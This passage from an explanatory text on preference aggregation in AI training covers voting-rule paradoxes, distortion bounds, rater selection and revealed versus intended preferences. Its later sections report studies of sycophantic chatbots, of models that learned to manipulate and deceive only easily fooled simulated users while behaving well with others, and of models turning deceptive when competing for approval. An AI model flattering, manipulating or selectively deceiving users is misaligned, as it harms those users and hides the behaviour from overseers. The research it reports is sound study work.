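The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the option with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs that developers pick at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Direct preference optimisation follows the same rule under similar assumptions.

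Suppose that 60 people rank summariser A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. If all 100 compare every pair, the wins are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet B gets the highest fitted score. The scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, but 60 per cent actually do. If A, B and C were answers that one model was equally likely to give before training, training with a drift penalty of 0.1 could make B about 21 times as likely as A.

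If the developers remove C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by 60 to 40. Removing C lowers the support A needs to come first from more than two-thirds of the raters to just over half.

There is a case for B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable options over divisive ones, though critics say this rewards blandness. The influence of C is harder to defend. All 100 people rank C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse copy of B. B's supplier could then move B ahead of A by entering that copy.

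Raters can exploit the rule too. If the 60 supporters of A falsely mark C as better than B, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards such tactics, though some rules resist particular kinds. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first person gives it 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 that this person thinks right, but the median stays at 6.

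Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. The reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many of these pairwise votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, so discarding the size of the majority moves A from second place to first.

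### Scores that contradict everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences. Everyone in the example prefers B to C, and B scores higher. A real reward model may fail to do even this, because it calculates scores from features that many answers share and so cannot fit each answer's score separately.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that compute a weighted sum of features. They proved that standard training can make such a model score option Y above option X even when every rater prefers X. Training can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when majority preferences form no cycle and the model could have expressed that ranking.

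For example, suppose 60 of 100 raters like figures in a summary and dislike anecdotes, but would accept one more anecdote to get one more figure. The other 40 like anecdotes and dislike figures, but would accept one more figure to get one more anecdote. All 100 therefore prefer a summary with one more of each. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons are between summaries that differ by four figures or by one anecdote. The best-fitting weights are then about +0.10 for each figure and −0.41 for each anecdote, so the summary that everyone prefers scores 0.30 lower.

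Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids both failures. It ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote, as far as the features allow, and never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule as presented needs a full ranking from every person, but most raters compare only a few pairs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) addresses the case where each person provides only some comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that the failure of unanimity extends to more complex reward models. These proofs show that the failures can occur, but do not measure how often real reward models contradict all their raters.

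### Strength of feeling

Suppose 51 people each gain 1 unit of benefit from summariser A, and 49 each gain 10 units from summariser B. A wins the vote by 51 to 49, although it provides 51 units of benefit in total and B would provide 490. The votes record which summariser each person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot on users' comparisons makes it mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the grant to afford college.

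Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Ordinary reward modelling does get the order right under the fairly natural condition that hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. The grant breaks this condition because its value varies much more between students than the value of general advice does.

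People's inconsistency can help. Someone with a weak preference may choose almost at random, while someone with a strong preference rarely picks the wrong option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a separate Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (benefit from A − benefit from B))

Benefits range from 0 to 1, and β, here unrelated to the drift penalty, describes how reliably people choose what benefits them more. As people choose more reliably, their votes carry less information about how much more one option benefits them. Suppose the 51 people gain 0.1 from A and the 49 gain 1 from B. With a β of 5, the 51 pick A only 62 per cent of the time, and B wins with 68 per cent of all votes. With a β of 50, they pick A 99 per cent of the time, and A wins with 51 per cent.

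To measure the resulting loss, Gölz and colleagues use *distortion*. This is the best average benefit that any system could provide, divided by the average benefit that the chosen method provides, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

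(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

An ordinary reward model can do worse. If nothing limits how far training moves the service from its starting point, the reward model's distortion is at most the square of this number. Under the same condition, its worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β, twice the best possible.

| β | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for an ordinary reward model |
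|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose that 20 per cent of people gain 1 from summariser A and nothing from many others, while the other 80 per cent gain nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. With a β of 5, every summariser, including A, wins almost exactly half its comparisons. No one could tell from the votes that A is better, although its average benefit is 0.2 and that of each of the others is 0.08.

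Limiting drift can make an ordinary reward model's distortion grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a case in which raters mostly compare two answers, a and b, with a third, c, and rarely with each other. The fitted scores match the comparisons with c well and rank b above a, although a is far better on average. Since the starting model almost never writes c, the drift limit prevents training from choosing it. Training therefore has to choose between a and b, and it picks b.

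These figures depend on the strong assumptions that benefits are comparable between people, that everyone chooses with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Gölz and colleagues also consider one request at a time, so they leave out errors that arise when a reward model generalises to new requests. Distortion describes the worst-case population, so a figure of 2.53 does not mean that users of a typical service lose 60 per cent of the possible benefit. The same reasoning applies to public rankings such as Arena's, where the top model may be less useful to the average visitor than one further down.

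Asking each person more questions can help more than asking more people. With one comparison each, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart. How long someone takes to decide can also be a clue to how strongly they feel.

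### Other rules and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a spread of scores for each answer. In one version of this *distributional preference learning*, every answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a normal distribution. A wide spread warns developers that people judged similar answers in different ways. The spread doesn't shrink to zero with more data, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of comparisons.

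They tested the idea on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half the comparisons raters had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one, but the reward model did not know which instruction applied. They then tried *jailbreaks*, requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Jailbreaks where it preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness comparisons it predicted correctly |
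|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is taken from near the bottom of the predicted spread, so an answer has to do well by both standards to score highly. Using it almost halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary model, but reduced helpfulness by two points. Someone still has to decide how cautious the score should be, and if it is very cautious, good answers that a few people dislike also get lower scores.

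*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no scores. It looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons, and allows a random mix of answers if no single answer qualifies. For the 23 people in the Condorcet cycle, the solution is to use summariser A for 3 requests in 11, B for 7 and C for 1. None of the three summarisers, used alone, would win a majority against this mix. Nobody can list every possible answer from a large language model, so developers approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself.

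Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion in their table, with or without a limit on drift. C also has no effect on its result in the example with 60 and 40 people, because A beats each rival and so gets every request. But 40 people then always get their last choice. Where there is a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance.

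Another approach is to protect the people who would fare worst. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone 2 units of benefit with one that gives half the people 3 units and the other half 1. The averages are equal. The first answer is better under a rule that counts only the benefit to the worst-off, and also under one that multiplies the benefits, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Using either rule requires knowing how much people benefit, which cannot be determined from a single comparison per person. Such rules can also let a small group with extreme demands control the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this danger about giving more weight to extreme preferences in general.

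Other rules are meant to stop near-duplicates from distorting the result. If a language model writes 50 paraphrases of one answer, a rival's score depends mostly on how it does against that answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so the 50 paraphrases together count about as much as one answer. Developers then have to decide when two answers are close. The guarantee that the method works also assumes that people are almost indifferent between near-identical answers. In the earlier example, everyone could tell that C was worse than B, and B would still come first, ahead of A, even if B and C each counted for half as much as A.

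Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, requires agreement across political divides. Stanford describes its formula as splitting each rating of a note into several parts. One part reflects how generous the rater is, another how well the note fits the rater's political outlook, and a third how good the note is apart from these. A note appears only if the third part is high enough, so the larger camp cannot get a note published just by outvoting the smaller one. However, a correct note may never appear if only one side rates it helpful.

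### Whose judgements count

Under every rule, the result depends on who the raters are. In the example with three summarisers, B comes first if 60 per cent of raters favour A, and A comes first if 70 per cent do. A developer who recruits raters from a different website could change the winner without changing the rule or the services.

Conitzer and colleagues list where developers have usually found raters, including the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. These sources are convenient, but they do not ensure that the raters resemble the people who will use the service. Bachmann and colleagues add that the people an AI system affects are usually not the ones who label its data. For example, a misleading report from the research assistant might lead a school to change its timetable, which would affect a teacher there even if she had never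 used the assistant.

Where the raters come from makes a measurable difference, as Movva and colleagues showed by comparing Reddit users with paid annotators. Anthropic's dataset gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context, meaning information that the reward model lacks. In one version of the distributional model, hidden context accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness, 23 per cent for harmlessness and 47 per cent when the two were combined. In another version, the figures were 37, 47 and 59 per cent. Both versions showed considerable variation even when all the raters had the same instructions. Some of it may come from mistakes and changes of mind rather than differences in values.

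Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to choose raters more fairly. Developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the affected people elect representatives. People could also pass their vote to someone they trust. Small children would need others to speak for them. Some questions call for expert judgement, so equal votes are not always the right choice.

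A representative sample can still contain too little data from small groups. If 1 per cent of users are blind and developers collect 10,000 comparisons from a perfect cross-section of users, about 100 will come from blind users. The developers could collect extra comparisons from blind users and adjust the weights afterwards, but only if they have thought of blind users as a group and know which users are blind.

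### Sending different people to different services

Much of this conflict arises because everyone has to use the same service. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to choosing a restaurant, where a group with very different tastes can split up instead of forcing a minority to eat food it hates. If a router gives summariser A to the 51 people who prefer it and B to the other 49, the total benefit is 541 units, compared with 490 from the best single choice.

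The router needs information about what each user prefers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a method based on groups of users that developers specify in advance. These groups can overlap, since a user may be a parent, a teacher and a beginner in statistics. Twenty such yes-or-no traits allow more than a million combinations, far too many to learn separately. The method instead keeps a preferred mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for a user's groups. Each comparison a user makes updates the mixes for all of that user's groups.

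With enough data, the method guarantees every group the limit on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. The smaller a group is, the more data the method needs in total, because fewer of the comparisons come from that group's members. The guarantee is much stronger for a group whose members agree. If almost all of them have the same favourite answer and the drift limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the ideal value.

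Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, giving the method only one simulated comparison from each person. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible answers to a question, but it is a fair test of whether groups can be useful when developers have only one comparison per person.

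Personal scores adapt to each user. Few people provide enough comparisons to train a separate reward model, so developers typically train a shared one and use a handful of comparisons to estimate how much each user cares about a few common features. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal scores can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. For example, a parent who has welcomed good news about the four-day week may get increasingly favourable summaries of it.

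Separate services work best when people care only about what they receive themselves. Stanford distinguishes such *private* preferences from *nosy* ones, which concern what other people receive. Despite the dismissive name, nosy preferences include not wanting a stranger to get instructions for a bomb, or not wanting an assistant to reveal one's address to others. Giving the person who objects a stricter service does not stop the stranger from getting the instructions elsewhere.

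Respecting everyone's freedom can even lead to a cycle. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with an example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If Prude decides about his own reading, nobody reading ranks above Prude reading. If Lewd decides about his, Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading. Yet both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. A rule that lets each person decide about his own reading, and also follows any preference they share, therefore ranks every outcome below another, so none is best.

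Conitzer and colleagues point out that a pool of separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that systems built for groups with different goals may conflict. Some decisions also cannot be split, such as a government's choice of one system that affects all its citizens.

The research assistant can give teachers and parents summaries in different styles without harming anyone. But naming a pupil who appears in a court record affects the pupil, whichever service the reader uses. A limit on naming her protects her only if every service in the pool follows it. The developers therefore again need one rule for everyone, and the people whose judgements settle it should include some who might be named.

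## What people say they prefer and what they intend

An aggregation rule can only combine the judgements people give. If 10,000 people each click in haste, even a perfect rule will only record those hasty clicks precisely.

The father with the recipe app lacks information about his daughter's diabetes, so he doesn't ask for carbohydrate counts. People can also have all the facts and still make choices they wouldn't endorse. He may pick the first recipe on the screen because dinner is late, cook the same few dishes out of habit, or keep using an app because it praises whatever he makes. His wishes also change over time. He wants another cake video at eleven at night, but the next morning he wishes he had gone to bed.

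*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes some evidence about how haste may affect people's choices. An audit of Facebook found that its news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from these friends about as much as posts from friends of their own race or religion. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory imitation of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

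People tend to stick to habit and explore too little, so their past choices understate how much variety they would like. Correcting for this is awkward because developers must recommend things that users' behaviour suggests they do not want.

### The inversion problem

Developers face what Kleinberg and colleagues call an *inversion problem* when they must infer someone's mental state from behaviour alone. A submarine commander can work out the distance to the sea floor from the time a sonar pulse takes to return because she knows the speed of sound in water. A developer with a record of clicks needs a comparable theory of how wishes turn into clicks, and collecting more clicks won't supply one.

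Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's software detects how quickly he finishes them and orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts what he will eat very accurately, but he would like to get rid of it. The manufacturer profits only if owners are happy with the pantry in the long run, so its greed does not explain the growing orders.

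Inferring what experts think from what they do is also an inversion problem. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model trained to predict what radiologists write will learn the diagnoses they made when tired along with the good ones, and Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such system that accounts for how long the doctor had been working. Correcting users' votes with expert judgements, as *Meta-Router* does, therefore replaces a large inversion problem with another that is probably smaller.

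*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a simple mathematical model of how platforms can go wrong when they infer what people want from what they do. In the model, a user watches a stream of videos, and an impulsive part and a thoughtful part of him determine when he stops. Each video appeals to the impulsive part with probability p, and if it does, he goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful part decides whether to leave.

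The thoughtful part gains v on average from each video while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video it stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further videos bring it nothing and still cost W, but the user cannot leave until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive part. This gives

expected videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

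expected net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the time when the user is still interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps him there. If the net benefit would be negative, the thoughtful part of the user doesn't open the app. The probability p measures what Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*, the quality that makes someone reach for one more potato chip.

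With W set to 1 and v to 1.5, different kinds of content give these results:

| Content | p | q | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.833 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | none | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits sees the same improvement in the second and third rows, from five videos to six, even though one change made the user better off and the other cut his benefit by 40 per cent. If the company keeps making its videos more moreish and changes nothing else, each test shows longer visits until the user abruptly quits, and visits are longest at the point where he gains nothing from them.

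Appealing to impulse is not always bad, because moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then peaks at about 2.8, when p is 0.37. Visits keep getting longer, though, until p reaches 0.82, when he watches about 9.5 videos and again gains nothing. Longer visits therefore indicate greater benefit only until p reaches 0.37, and the company cannot tell from the length of visits where that point is.

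In this model the company is already trying to make its users happy, so better intentions would not help. The model assumes that the user knows roughly what a visit will be worth to him. Someone who overestimates it would keep coming back after he should have quit. Kleinberg and colleagues also count the thoughtful part's preferences as the person's real ones, which fits potato chips well but fits less well when someone's long-term plans are joyless and his impulses do him good.

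In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed, and asked the users about both. The ranking favoured tweets with more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose to the most recent ones. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead of their engagement reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more tweets from their own side.

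### Flattery and the thumbs-up

Explicit ratings avoid the mistake of treating every click as a sign of what someone wants, but they are vulnerable to *sycophancy*, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

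The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but testing changes separately can miss the effects of combining them, whether harmful or helpful.

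User feedback misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to launch the new version. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, though none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when user tests look good. User feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update, so we can't conclude that users simply wanted flattery. People who had liked individual answers in a test may have judged the model differently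 after using it for a weekend.

An experiment can show more clearly whether people rate flattery highly even when it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel. The expanded version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers 11 language models and three experiments with 2,405 participants.

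Overall, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit community. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who got the critical replies, those who got the sycophantic ones changed as follows:

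| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The participants still preferred the sycophantic replies. In two experiments that Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, one using an imagined dispute and the other the live chat, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again. They also trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more. If a developer had trained a reward model on these participants' preferences, it would have learned to favour replies that discourage apologies.

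The live chat is limited as a test of sycophancy because it had no balanced chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot's harshness. No one had established who was at fault in these real conflicts either, and some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined disputes are stronger on this point, since the community had already judged who was at fault. The live chat study also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation and did not check whether they later apologised.

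Asking users whether an answer was fair would probably not have exposed the problem, because participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. This made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed their judgement.

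Training on user feedback can also make a model sycophantic only toward certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them for better ratings. When only a small minority of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Using another language model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers gave the simulated users their weaknesses, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but provides little evidence of how often it does.

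In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, though more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Users rated conversations with a potential for distortion more favourably than ordinary ones. A language model classified the conversations, and a risk of distortion is not proof of harm, but the ratings follow the same pattern as in the experiments.

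### Competition for approval

Even in a market with many services, letting users who dislike flattery switch to another service may protect them little, because people choose between services using much the same judgements that they give as ratings. Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services, like addictive products, could win demand through their appeal rather than their value.

This can happen without any supplier intending it. Suppose that people's approval of a service is the sum of its value to them and its *appeal*, meaning everything that makes them like it without serving them better. Suppose too that the two vary independently among services, and that appeal varies twice as much. If one unit is the standard deviation of value, the best-liked of 20 services will have an approval about 4.2 units above average, of which only 0.8 comes from value. With 100 services, these figures rise to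 5.6 and 1.1.

Users gain a little from the extra competition in this example, but the difference between how good the winner seems and how good it is grows from about 3.3 units to 4.5. If appeal tends to come at the expense of value, with a correlation below −0.5, the best-liked service is on average less valuable than a typical one, and adding competitors lowers its value further.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three kinds of contest. Success came with more dishonesty in all of them:

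| Contest | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

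These are relative increases. A rise of 188.6 per cent nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but if one post in 200 contained some before training, about three in 200 would afterwards. Deception and success rose together, but the figures do not show that the deception caused the success. The main limitation is that the customers were simulated. They may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, and the experiment cannot establish how many real buyers would discover the deception and buy elsewhere.

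Competition works for users when they can discover that a product has served them badly. A shop that sells blunt knives loses its customers once they use the knives, but a person whose chatbot has talked him out of apologising to his sister may never connect the silence that follows with the advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might come to like sycophantic models less if something made the sycophancy visible, much as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

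Another difficulty arises when one service passes work to others. If the research assistant's router learns from ratings, it will send more of the parents' questions to a summariser that tells them what they hope to hear. The parents see only the finished report, so they don't know that the suppliers are competing in this way.

### Asking later, and asking why

The simplest fix is to ask people again after the pleasure has worn off. The recipe app could ask the father at breakfast whether last night's hour of cake videos was worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a company can survey a small sample, learn how behaviour relates to considered opinion for different kinds of user and content, and apply the result to everyone else. In their example, a survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that young athletes regret it much less.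 The pantry could then respond differently to an empty bag in a 50-year-old's home than in a young athlete's.

They also suggest comparing behaviours that need different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article takes almost none, while reading to the end or writing a comment takes more. If people often click on articles but rarely finish them, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. Relying on the more deliberate behaviour reduces the error but does not remove it, because even a comment can be impulsive. To estimate what people would want if they acted without haste, developers need a mathematical model of how haste affects choices, and psychology has few that are precise enough.

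When a company surveys users later, the people who reply may not be typical. Suppose a service serves 60 of 100 users well and 40 badly. A month later, half the satisfied users answer a survey, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do, because most of those have left. The company receives 34 answers, and 88 per cent are favourable. It can reduce this bias by following up with people who have left, but that is expensive. By the time the answers arrive, the company may also have changed several services, which makes it harder to trace an answer back to one of them.

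Asking people for feedback a month later helps if they have since discovered the problem, but not if they still hold a mistaken belief. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's value judgements or suggestions in ways they regretted, but stayed high when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

Developers could instead ask people for their reasons. A single comparison doesn't show why someone chose an option. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that she likes small classes or the liberal arts, not that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. An ordinary reward model doesn't use common sense to rule out unlikely reasons, so it may attribute her choice partly to every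 difference between the options.

People's explanations of their preferences are not always right. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, a parent who prefers a summary because it flatters her opinion is likely to say, sincerely, that it was clearer.

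### Letting people edit what a model has inferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people check the model's explanation of their choices. For each subject, such as films, their method first prompts a language model for reasons someone might choose one option over another. It groups the reasons into 10 or 15 broad features, such as emotional depth or suspense, and scores every option on each feature. The preference model then learns only how much a person cares about these features, and its inferences can be shown in words. After someone picks a film, she might read that she likes suspense and isn't into action, and she can correct either statement.

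They tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Some saw no inferences, some could confirm or remove each one, and the rest could change its strength on a five-point scale. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted choices that it had not learned from:

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using the named features instead of the same number of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
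| Further gain when people could confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Further gain when people could change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the named features, before participants made any edits. The edits helped most after the first few choices and less as participants made more. For films, confirming or removing inferences gave no improvement, and the 0.7-point drop could easily be due to chance. Yet these participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their edits. People may like a description of themselves better because they helped write it, which would be a small instance of the inversion problem within the method proposed to solve it. The gains in the last two rows also depend on how much weight the edits receive. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose this weight after the experiment and checked it on participants whose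 data they had not used to choose it. A new subject area would need its own pilot study.

The experiment tested whether the method predicts people's next choices. That is the wrong test of intended preferences when people want to choose differently than they do. If the father tells the recipe app to stop treating him as a lover of cake videos and then watches six more, the test counts his correction as an error. To find out whether editing brings a service closer to what he intends, researchers would have to let people use the service with and without their edits for a while, then ask which version they were glad to have had. Editing still lets him tell the service that its conclusion about him is accurate but that he doesn't want it to act on it, which he can't do through clicks or ratings.

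### Measuring what happened

When a service has a clear purpose, developers can measure whether it achieves that purpose. The daughter's blood sugar is a better measure of a recipe app than her father's ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of software that assesses knees, which developers usually train on doctors' judgements, although patients can report how much their knees hurt. Doctors are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients, so software trained on their judgements will learn to miss them too.

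Outcomes take longer to arrive than ratings and depend more on chance. The girl's blood sugar also depends on her insulin, her exercise and a friend's birthday party. If better recipes raise the share of good weeks from 50 to 55 per cent, developers need about 1,560 weeks of records for each version of the app to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A gain of 10 points would require about a quarter as many. For much of what people ask of AI services, no one knows what to measure. Someone who asks whether to leave his job might end up richer, happier, closer to his family or none of these, and developers who choose which outcome to count are deciding what he should want.

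Developers can overoptimise a measured outcome, just as they can any other score. An app designed only to minimise a child's blood sugar will soon recommend dangerously small meals. A sensible target range and a few other measures would prevent this, but developers have to think to include them.

### Scoring advice by its result if followed

Drexler's 2019 report applies results-based scoring to advice. An adviser trained to produce good results can improve its score by giving better advice or by getting more people to take its advice. The second option gives it a reason to exaggerate, flatter and frighten. Drexler therefore proposes scoring advice by the result expected if the person follows it, whether or not they do.

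The argument takes two lines. If advice that people ignore has no effect, then

score by overall results = probability that people follow the advice × benefit if they do

score under Drexler's proposal = benefit if they do

Suppose the recipe app can tell parents to count carbohydrates at every meal, or it can tell them to cut out sugary drinks and praise everything else. Counting is worth 10 units, and 30 per cent of parents will do it. The advice about drinks is worth 4 units, and 90 per cent will follow it. If the app is scored by overall results, counting gets 3 and drinks get 3.6, but counting gets 6 if the app frightens parents enough that 60 per cent do it. Under Drexler's proposal, counting gets 10 with or without the scare and drinks get 4, so the app recommends counting and gains nothing by frightening parents.

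The proposal removes the reward for manipulation, which is an advantage over thumbs-up ratings. But in this example it also does less good. Among 100 parents, honest advice about counting produces 300 units of benefit and the advice about drinks produces 360. People often want advice they can live with, and a score that ignores whether anyone will follow the advice favours what is ideal in principle but hard to follow. The app could give both pieces of advice, explain what each requires, and let the parent decide, but it would then need some other way to choose which options to show.

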